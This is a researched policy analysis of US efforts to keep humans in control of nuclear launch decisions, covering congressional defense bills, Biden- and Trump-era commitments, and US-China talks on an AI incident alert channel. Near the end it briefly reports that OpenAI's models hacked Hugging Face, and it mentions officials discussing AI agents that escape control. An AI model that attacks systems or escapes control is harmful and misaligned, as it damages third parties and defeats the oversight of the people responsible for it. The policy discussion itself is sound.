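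The military was already using Claude in operations when the dispute arose. US forces used it in the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and on the first day of the war with Iran, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, Cronkite News, 2026).

Senator Slotkin's bill, introduced in March, covers the two uses that Anthropic had resisted, autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and adds nuclear launch. In these accounts, Anthropic and the Pentagon were not arguing about nuclear launch. The dispute was therefore more an opportunity to propose the nuclear ban than a reason for it. Members who wanted to limit military AI included the limit that was easiest to defend.

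The administration then moved further in the other direction on June 5, when President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The Arms Control Association links the wave of Senate bills to "growing unease" over these changes.

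Most of the lawmakers who proposed these measures were Democrats. Besides the four senators' bills with nuclear clauses, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, both Democrats, proposed a bill on autonomous weapons and military AI. Tom Cotton of Arkansas, a Republican, joined Kelly on another military AI bill in 2026, but it called for a study of whether reliance on AI makes troops lose essential skills and did not forbid anything.

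Coons and Reed introduced their bill on June 8, and the committee finished its NDAA two days later. The committee's Republican majority accepted most of the Coons–Reed language and large parts of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill into the base text, the draft a committee starts from. That text stays unless members vote to change it, so Democrats did not need to win a separate vote on the launch ban.

As the committee's ranking Democrat, Reed was well placed to get the language in. He and the Republican chairman, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, announced the finished bill together. The committee gave its approval soon after the bill was introduced, which suggests that the two sides had settled much of the wording beforehand. Republicans may have agreed with the ban, or they may have accepted it in exchange for something they cared about more. The committee met in closed session, so outsiders cannot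 tell which.

Wicker praised the bill only in general terms, saying in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *SASC Completes Markup of National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* that it took "thoughtful approaches on artificial intelligence, autonomous weapons", cheap munitions and cyber operations. According to the committee's summary, the bill "codifies in statute" the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI. The same item mentions "prohibited uses" but doesn't list them, so the summary doesn't show that the draft bans AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons.

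### What the votes measured

The Senate committee voted 18 to 9 to approve its bill. All nine opponents were Democrats, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)* (2026). They included Gillibrand, Slotkin and Kelly, who had each written a bill to limit military AI, and Warren, who had cosponsored the 2023 launch ban.

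The senators were voting on $1.15 trillion in defense spending, so this vote is poor evidence that Republicans support the launch ban or that the Democrats who wrote it oppose it. Kelly voted no even though the bill included his own AI provision. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that he objected to the price and to the administration's lack of transparency, pointing to an Iran war that Trump had started in defiance of Congress. He refused to give the administration "another blank check."

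The House votes reveal even less about the launch ban, because the House committee's bill does not contain one. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) gives the sequence:

- The House Armed Services Committee approved the bill by 44 to 12 in June.
- On June 30 the House rejected the proposed terms of debate, 198 to 224.
- On July 21 it accepted new terms, 214 to 211.
- On July 22 it passed the bill, 216 to 212.

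The large committee majority had almost disappeared by the final vote. One likely reason is that the terms of debate added the Safeguard American Voter Eligibility Act, a Republican elections bill, to the text the House would send to the Senate. The two parties could agree on much of the defense policy and still split over the elections bill.

Supporters of a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons do not seem to have forced a vote on the House floor. The new terms allowed 320 amendments, and the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists none on AI and nuclear launch among the first 260 or so. Nunn, who had supported both the 2023 bill and Lieu's amendment, offered at least eight amendments on other subjects, including Taiwan, hypersonic weapons and blockchain networks. He supported human control of nuclear launch but did not make it a priority, and the same is probably true of most supporters.

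The House adopted two related Democratic amendments by voice vote, as part of large batches. André Carson of Indiana won a requirement that the Pentagon publish unclassified summaries of its reports on policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Emily Randall of Washington won an extension, to the end of 2035, of yearly checks on how well the nuclear command and control system can withstand cyberattacks. Republicans did not ask for a recorded vote on either. A launch ban might pass the same way, which would leave no record of who supported it.

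The bill stalled in the Senate before debate began. On July 14 senators voted 50 to 46 to limit debate on taking up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. The majority leader kept the option of trying again.

The House and Senate still had different texts in the autumn. On October 15, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, compared the bill the House had passed with the Senate committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not passed its own. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page has documents from the committee and floor stages but no compromise text.

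The launch ban therefore exists only in one committee's draft. To become law, it must survive talks with House negotiators, whose bill gives the Pentagon more discretion. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds a similar difference across the two bills, with the House more favorable to industry and the Senate at times "more rigid". If the negotiators do not finish before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the bill will expire and the Congress elected in November 2026 will have to start again.

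### Consensus, or a promise that costs nothing?

The consensus may be real, because the Republican majority accepted a statutory launch ban when it could have left the ban out or offered another statement of policy like section 1638. It also accepted rules on autonomous weapons that the administration might not welcome. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's provision would "effectively override" Trump's order, issued five days before the committee vote, to rewrite Directive 3000.09. Field sees both chambers' bills as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, so Republicans probably accepted these measures deliberately.

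Skeptics can answer that the ban is easy to support because nobody has to give anything up. The 2023 bill drew on a commitment the Pentagon had already made in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. No military service is publicly asking for an AI system that decides to launch nuclear weapons. A ban would not close a base or cancel a contract, so companies and members' constituents have no obvious reason to fight it.

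The rest of the Senate draft supports this view. It would authorize work on two new shorter-range nuclear weapons and add $400 million for a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile and its warhead, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A senator can therefore support both the launch ban and a larger arsenal. The draft would also reinforce the existing prohibition on reducing the alert level of land-based missiles. Lower alert levels might protect human judgment more than the launch ban would, because they could relieve some of the pressure on a president to fire the missiles before an attack destroys them, but they would require the military to change how it operates.

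Support also weakens when the limits cover uses of AI that the military may want. The committee left out Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting. On conventional weapons, the Arms Control Association judges that the draft largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous systems. Republicans who accepted the draft's ban also got provisions that encourage military AI.

Republican arguments against the launch ban itself are hard to find. The closest are the administration's demands for "any lawful use" and fewer "barriers", which concern military AI in general. This lack of stated opposition doesn't quite amount to agreement, because Congress could have passed the ban at any time since 2023 if everyone supported it and it had no drawbacks. Scarce floor time and low priority explain much of the delay. Some members may also dislike any law that affects the president's control of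 nuclear weapons, and they can let such a bill lapse without stating their objection.

The skeptics are probably right about why the ban has met so little resistance, but the agreement could still be sincere. Members of both parties appear to believe that a person should decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and that belief is easier to turn into law when doing so requires little sacrifice. Nobody has tested whether Republicans would defend the ban if a president or the military asked for an exception. A recorded vote on the ban alone or a Republican lead sponsor would be better evidence than anything available now.

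The Anthropic dispute also shows why a ban that merely restates policy could matter. If AI companies must accept any lawful use of their models, their contracts can no longer rule out particular uses, so the limits have to come from a statutory prohibition like the one in the Senate committee's draft.

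## Have successive presidents kept the nuclear rule?

President Trump has kept the Biden administration's 2022 promise of a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. His administration repeated it at the United Nations in October 2025 and in a report to a treaty conference in May 2026. But it also voted against a UN resolution on human control of nuclear systems, and Trump does not appear to have renewed the statement on nuclear launch that Joe Biden made with China's president, Xi Jinping, in 2024.

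### How the promise developed under Biden

In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created to study AI and defense, recommended that only people should authorize nuclear use. The 2023 launch bill cited this recommendation. According to Clarke's *Engaging the Younger Generations*, a survey of nuclear-armed states' positions for the Arms Control Association, the commission also wanted Washington to discuss AI's effect on crisis stability with both Russia and China. Crisis stability is how well rivals can get through a tense period without either feeling pressure to strike first.

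The commission did not oppose military AI. It predicted that AI would make finding and hitting targets "faster and more efficient". Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes this prediction in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

The Biden administration adopted the principle the next year. In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a conference on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) that they would keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In October the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions both to start and to stop using nuclear weapons.

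ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* says the sentence appeared in a paragraph about unintended escalation and calls it a first among the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognizes. Britain has a better claim to being first, because in June 2022 it had already promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI.

Clarke cites a 2012 Pentagon definition under which a weapon has a human in the loop if an operator must select and authorize the specific targets. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated attack, but the weapon can begin one without that person's approval. The definition suits launch decisions better than missile warning, because nobody selects a target when software judges whether a flash on a satellite image is a missile. It therefore leaves unclear what a person must do to stay in the loop during the warning stage.

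The promise in the posture review was a statement of intent for allies and rivals. In October 2024 the White House turned it into an instruction to officials. Its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions.

### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

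Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Clarke, they also discussed weighing risks more carefully when developing military AI.

This promise was narrower than the one in the posture review. It covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the steps that inform that decision or carry it out. An automatic launcher would violate it, but warning software would not, nor would AI that replaced launch crews in carrying out a president's order. The two leaders did not define human control or arrange any way to check each other's compliance.

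The statement still gave the commission part of what it had wanted, an affirmation from Beijing. A year later, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, took note of the Lima statement and urged other governments to make similar ones. Acting alone, Russia has since said in its report to the 2026 NPT conference that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces.

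### What the Trump administration has written

The best evidence of Trump's policy is the national report his administration prepared for the 2026 NPT conference. Clarke quotes the administration's promise in the report to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use. The promise applies "in all cases", a phrase Biden's Pentagon had also used. The United States told the conference that it had released the report and held a side event on it.

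The report's wording is much closer to the 2022 posture review than to section 1638, the statement of policy that Congress passed in 2024, though Clarke treats the report as reaffirming that section. Section 1638 refers only to executing the president's decisions. The report also covers the information those decisions are based on, so the administration promised more than Congress had declared.

The 2022 sentence required a human for "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision, and the administration dropped those four words in the 2026 version. A Pentagon lawyer might argue that the shorter version requires only one person somewhere in each stage, rather than one at every critical step. A critic could argue that it now also covers steps that are not critical. The change may be only editorial, because the administration had endorsed the longer wording the previous October.

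That endorsement is in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which France submitted to the UN on behalf of itself, the United States and Britain. The three governments restated their August 2022 promise almost word for word and called it "long-standing". The United States' own *Explanation of vote* (2025), which has the same date, refers other delegations to the joint text for more on the American position. The Trump administration therefore accepted a Biden-era commitment as its own.

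The administration has not replaced the 2022 posture review. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, told senators on March 3, 2026 that it would not conduct a formal review of its own, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. Colby also called the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "very good". Declaratory policy is what a government says publicly about its nuclear weapons, including when it might use them. That term ended before the Pentagon wrote the 2022 sentence, so Colby's praise could have meant a return to a policy without it. The NPT report, which came two months later, makes that unlikely.

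The Pentagon is conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), Colby describes a "relook at the employment guidance", which concerns the duties of Strategic Command's commander and the defense secretary's powers. Pentagon officials wanted to give the White House more nuclear options.

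This review could affect human control more than any public statement, because employment guidance shapes the plans a president chooses from. If the review leads to a longer list of options, software that drafts or ranks them might also become more attractive, though this is a guess. CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* describes the 2026 National Defense Strategy, the administration's main published strategy, as "relatively light on details" about nuclear posture.

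The October 2024 framework is more vulnerable than the promise itself. Trump could withdraw it without Congress, and his later orders on military AI, including the June 2026 memorandum on removing barriers to deployment, favor speed. It is uncertain whether the framework's prohibition is still in force. If it is not, the United States still tells other countries it will keep a human in the loop, but its agencies have lost a direct order to do so.

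The launch ban in the Senate committee's fiscal 2027 bill covers only the decision to launch, so an administration that stands by its NPT report would have little reason to dispute the ban's substance. It could still prefer a policy that the president can revise alone.

### Why Washington voted no at the United Nations

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly took up AI in nuclear command and control for the first time. In its resolution, it demanded that people keep control and oversight of these systems and urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Governments would report to relevant forums on how they carry out those policies, but only voluntarily and without prejudice to their national security.

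Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States voted against the text in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee for disarmament and security. The committee approved it by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it on December 1 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state supported it, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

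The joint statement with Britain and France gave one reason, that the resolution did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The complaint has some basis. The resolution describes several dangers, including hacking, biased data and false outputs, but the benefits it mentions all concern disarmament. It does not mention more secure communications and early-warning networks, which Congress had listed as opportunities in section 1638.

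The resolution also asks for more than the American promise does. It calls for human control of an entire communications system, which could include routine software that plays no part in a presidential decision. The three governments did not raise this point or object to the request that they publish and explain their policies, but either could have influenced their votes.

A second resolution, on military AI in general, is better evidence of a change under Trump. The United States voted for a similar text in 2024. In 2025, it voted against the resolution, along with only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, while 167 countries voted in favor. In their *Explanation of vote*, American diplomats said the administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", although the resolution mainly arranged informal discussions in Geneva. They did welcome engagement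 with other countries on military AI "outside the UN".

Klare connects both votes to Trump's view of AI as a race for global dominance. That view is a good explanation for the vote on military AI in general, because the American position changed with the president, but it explains the nuclear vote less well. The nuclear resolution was new, so Biden never had to take a position on it, and two allies with different views of the UN gave the same reason for not supporting it. A Democratic administration might have opposed it too.

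Washington could oppose the resolution and keep the rule at home because, under a national policy, American officials decide what "in the loop" requires and can revise the policy without explaining themselves to anyone abroad. Under an international commitment, other governments can ask whether a particular system complies, propose definitions and raise the subject again. A resolution like this one creates similar pressure, although it is not legally binding despite the word "demands". The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session.

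American diplomats doubted that such pressure would achieve much. In their statement on the year's nuclear resolutions, they said the obstacle to disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements" but the failure of China and Russia to engage in meaningful arms control. They have a point about the AI resolution. No nuclear-armed state supported it, so it is unlikely to change how those states build their systems.

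But the no vote may make it harder for the United States to ask Beijing or Moscow how they keep people in control, since the resolution it opposed urged governments to explain that. The answers would be useful, because governments do not agree on terms. Russia, for example, objects to the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because, it argues, the phrase has no clear legal definition. Clarke finds that the major nuclear-armed states are not discussing how to apply or enforce the principle they all profess.

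Other countries are still pressing the issue. On December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, but their absence is poor evidence of their views on AI, because the United States, Britain and France reject the treaty itself.

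### Practice, written policy and the statement with China

Outsiders know less about practice than about policy, because the military does not let them inspect its launch systems. Commanders' remarks suggest that AI is taking on more of the work that surrounds a decision. In October 2024 the head of Strategic Command said that advanced AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". By March 2026 a new commander was calling AI, which helps interpret large flows of data, "integral" to the command's mission.

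Kimball, who quotes both remarks, warns that faster processing may weaken human oversight of nuclear decisions and of the plans behind them. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* lists nuclear command and control among Strategic Command's responsibilities, so the command's use of AI could extend to warning and communications. Neither commander's remark suggests that software can order a launch. But officers could come to depend on AI for most of what they tell a president while every administration kept repeating the 2022 sentence.

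The written policy has survived a change of president and party, though in a different kind of document. The 2022 posture review informed the guidance for nuclear planning that the Pentagon updated in 2024. Trump's versions of the promise come from papers for diplomatic meetings, which show what the government is willing to say abroad but may have less effect on planners at Strategic Command. The strategy review could strengthen the promise's effect on planning by including it in new guidance, or weaken it by leaving it out.

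The Lima statement has fared worse. Clarke's survey, from mid-2026, cites no joint American and Chinese affirmation after Lima. It does not cover what leaders said later in the year, including at the first summit of the United States, Russia and China. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published an expert's reaction to that summit in November.

The administration had an obvious opportunity to repeat the Lima wording in October 2025, because the UN resolution quoted it. The joint explanation of the vote left it out, which is not surprising because the other two countries that shared the text had no part in the Lima meeting. In its separate statement, the United States did not mention Lima either, and it criticized China at length for expanding its nuclear arsenal.

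Neither government appears to have renounced the Lima statement. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China called it essential that people take "ultimate responsibility" and that weapons systems stay under human control, so each government still separately supports some version of the rule. Trump and Xi could renew the statement with a single sentence at a summit.

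## What talks on frontier AI has the United States held with China?

Official talks on AI risk between the United States and China began in Geneva in May 2024, lapsed for more than two years and resumed in New York in September 2026. The two governments have since announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They do not appear to have said publicly what would count as an incident. President Trump still rejects limits on AI development.

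| Meeting | Main participants | AI agenda | Announced result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 14, 2024 | White House and State Department officials; Chinese Foreign Ministry | Risk and safety, including military uses | No specific agreement |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Whether to reopen talks | Agreement to hold a government dialogue |
| New York, September 20–21, 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; Vice Premier He Lifeng | Shared risks and incident alerts | Agreement to meet again |
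| Washington, September 23–25, 2026 | Trump and Xi | AI, alongside trade and military communications | A regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 19, 2026 | Trump and Xi | Safety coordination and military AI | Agreement on human involvement, according to Bessent |

### Geneva, May 2024

The Geneva session was the first official dialogue on AI between the United States and China, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The session grew out of a November 2023 summit between Presidents Biden and Xi in Woodside, California.

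Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, led the American team with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department also sent officials, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). China sent officials from its ministries of science and industry, its economic planning agency, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

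The two governments wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used earlier climate talks. Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing AI risk. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the session "a mismatch" because American technical experts met with Chinese political and foreign policy officials.

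No second session followed under Biden, and the reasons are not well documented. The mismatch probably made another meeting less attractive. Time was also short, since the US presidential election was less than six months away and Biden left office in January 2025. The two presidents did address AI in their statement on nuclear launch, made in Lima in November 2024. Asia Society, writing before the new talks began, called that statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

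Biden's team seems to have wanted the dialogue to continue. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who urged the incoming Trump team to "pick up that dialogue" but found the team uninterested. The same person described the new administration's view of AI as "far more laissez-faire". The Geneva channel and Center's post at the State Department both lapsed.

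### The Beijing agreement, May 2026

The administration became interested in talks again when Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026. Chow (2026) writes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Mythos showed "unprecedented cyberattack capabilities" and worried officials in both countries. Before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, American and Chinese officials quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel. A senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication on AI like the ones it already had in other areas.

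Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. On May 19, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the United States and China, as leading AI powers, needed to work together (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). But by July the governments had announced few details, and in early September *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called it "remarkable" that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

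### The New York meeting, September 2026

Four days before the New York meeting, Bessent said the United States was willing to discuss "shared risks" and ways to avoid "bifurcation of our two systems", meaning a split into separate technological worlds. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, also quote him as expecting to cover both open and closed models. Anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's supervision, while the developer of a closed model controls access to it. The distinction matters because many of China's leading models are open.

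Treasury Secretary Bessent was chosen to lead the talks, although an American diplomat or technology official might have seemed a more natural choice. A senior administration official told Curi and Caputo that Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, were already "the point guys on China". AI therefore joined an existing series of economic talks.

Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng and China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, at JPMorgan's headquarters on Sunday, September 20. The bank took no part in the talks but lent the space because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of midtown Manhattan. Lower-level teams continued the talks on Monday.

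Each government had doubts about the other's safeguards. Before the meeting, ThePrint reported that Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said Chinese officials were concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. Bessent later complained that Chinese models could be 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones but came without guardrails. Both concerns could be right, and either would be a reason to want early warning from the other side.

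According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Americans had planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They also planned to ask AI companies in both countries to share information about threats. At the meeting, Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a communication channel, not anything like a treaty.

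Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. The exclusion was significant because Beijing has wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than any other issue. The two sides agreed to meet again on AI but did not set a date, place or format.

China's first public account was a report by the state news agency Xinhua, carried in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). It described consultations on trade and the economy and mentioned in only one sentence that the teams had also discussed AI. It did not mention the alert proposal.

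Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the countries had held their first dialogue on AI. They had already held official talks in Geneva, but this was the first dialogue under the Trump administration. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* describes it that way. It was probably also the first between the economic officials who now run the talks. According to the White House's account of the Geneva meeting, the Treasury sent nobody, and the account does not mention China's commerce ministry.

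### Trump's public position and the Washington summit

Trump rejected limits on AI in the days around the New York meeting. On September 22, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. On September 24, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump posted that "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI, would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China held the same position and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department.

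The claim about China was partly right. That month the Chinese Foreign Ministry had objected to calls from American AI companies to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". But hours after Trump's post, Xi stood beside him and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Roytburg (2026) sees a gap between the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

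The summit seemed likely to end without a result on AI until late on Friday, September 25, when the White House released a list of outcomes. The *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both on Saturday, so Beijing had accepted the idea of a channel within a week of Bessent's proposal.

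Each government issued its own text, and the two differ slightly. The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while China's State Council said "in November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese text also uses "AI" throughout, although the White House had announced that both sides agreed to say "super intelligence". These differences suggest that the governments had agreed on an outline but not a detailed joint document.

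At the summit, the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

Trump then seemed to play down what the two governments had just announced. In late September, he said he did not want an AI safety deal with China, according to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026). He may have meant a deal that would restrict American companies, which an alert channel would not do. In that case, he could support the channel without contradicting himself. It is less clear whether officials below the president had permission to agree to anything more.

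### From October to the Shenzhen summit

In an interview published on October 3, Bessent said the companies building AI had to accept responsibility for its risks. When asked about executives who wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." According to the interview, the United States still planned to propose a system for warning of serious incidents, although both governments had announced one a week earlier. Most likely, they had agreed to create a channel but had not yet negotiated how it would work.

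Bessent gave more detail in a November 10 speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Besides the alert channel, he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing had not been part of the September announcement. The exchange would not require either country to adopt the other's practices.

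A week later, the channel's basic rules were still unpublished, including who would staff it and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Trump again opposed global rules on AI, and Xi again urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The tone was warm, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent through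 data centers abroad.

The most important result came out the next day, when Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This comes close to renewing the Lima statement. It is broader because it covers military decisions in general, but weaker because the Lima statement called for human "control", and a person could be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

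Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, first as covering "any" military decision and then as covering only "major" operations. A nuclear launch would fall under both versions, but a small drone strike might fall under only the first. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, and there does not seem to be a joint text that would settle the wording.

Neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the new dialogue. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two sides may have counted the summit as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

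### How an incident alert would work

Officials have described the purpose of the alerts but not the procedure. A warning would probably have to pass through five steps:

1. **An AI system causes or threatens serious harm.** The proposal covers incidents that threaten national security, according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. In New York, Bessent and He discussed AI agents that escape control, and groups other than governments that use AI for cyber or biological attacks. Neither side has published a threshold.
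2. **The company tells its own government.** Private companies run most frontier models, so officials may not know of an incident unless the developer reports it. The announced terms do not mention any duty to report.
3. **The government decides whether to send an alert.** It would have to judge how serious the incident is and whether it could affect the other country.
4. **A message goes to the other capital.** Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. But a telephone needs someone to answer it, and neither government has named the office that would.
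5. **The other government responds.** It could protect its own networks, look for the same problem in its own models or ask for more information. No announced rule requires it to do any of these things.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, according to Roytburg. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing would have traced the attack to American computers and might have suspected the US government. Beijing could have learned from a prompt alert that a company had lost control of its model, which kind of system to look for and what the company was doing to stop it.

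Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had attacked the bank deliberately would have reason to send the same one. The channel has no announced way to check an alert, so it would work best if officials had already built some trust by using it for less serious incidents.

The public terms do not say what a government may withhold, so each side would presumably decide for itself. A useful warning could leave out the model's code, the company's trade secrets, the exact method of an attack and how the government learned of the incident. Withholding the attack method may be safer, since the other country's hackers could use a detailed account to repeat the attack.

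Either government might prefer not to alert the other to an incident, because doing so would mean admitting a failure, revealing something about what its models can do and perhaps embarrassing an important company. Officials are most tempted to stay silent when an incident seems unlikely to cross the border, which is also when they know least about how far it will spread. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America expected limited results from the talks, but told ThePrint that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point.

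### What larger agreements would require

An alert channel requires very little compared with other proposals. It applies only after something has gone wrong, and it lets both countries build whatever models they like. Bessent's exchange of testing practices would take place before a model's release, but it would also be voluntary.

Common testing rules would go much further. The two governments would have to agree on which models to test, which results are too dangerous and what a company must do after a bad result. Each would also want evidence that the other was applying the rules. Even agreeing on which models to test is difficult. Before the New York meeting, the consultant Paul Triolo thought the two sides might try to agree on "what defines a frontier AI model", but they have not announced a definition.

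Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more ambitious plan to the UN Security Council on September 23. Governments would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Bessent and He instead began with alerts and have announced no verification. Starting with alerts is easier, but without verification each government has to rely on the other's word.

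A mutual pause would require the most from both governments. Each would have to restrain its own companies and confirm that the other was doing the same, perhaps by inspecting data centers. Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk all called in September for the industry to slow work on its most advanced models, but neither government wants a pause. Trump and Bessent say the United States cannot lose its lead, and China's Foreign Ministry has criticized the calls to slow down.

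### What survived the change of administration

Biden and Trump both came to accept that the United States should discuss AI risks with China, and both discussed human control of military AI with Xi. But Trump's administration let the talks lapse and returned to them only after a new American model, Mythos, had alarmed both governments, so in practice he did not inherit the policy from Biden. Without the Mythos release, his administration might never have resumed the talks.

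Very little of how the Geneva talks were organized carried over to the new ones. The National Security Council and the State Department led the Geneva talks for the United States, while the Treasury leads the new ones with help from the trade representative. On the Chinese side, a vice premier responsible for economic talks has replaced a department of the Foreign Ministry. The new officials are more senior, so they can reach their presidents more easily, but they also have to negotiate over tariffs, farm goods and rare earths.

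The agenda also changed. Brookings describes the Geneva meeting as focused on military uses of AI. The New York talks concentrated on incidents, cyberattacks and non-state groups, and military AI returned to the agenda only at the Shenzhen summit. The New York talks did not cover chip export controls, although Beijing keeps raising them.

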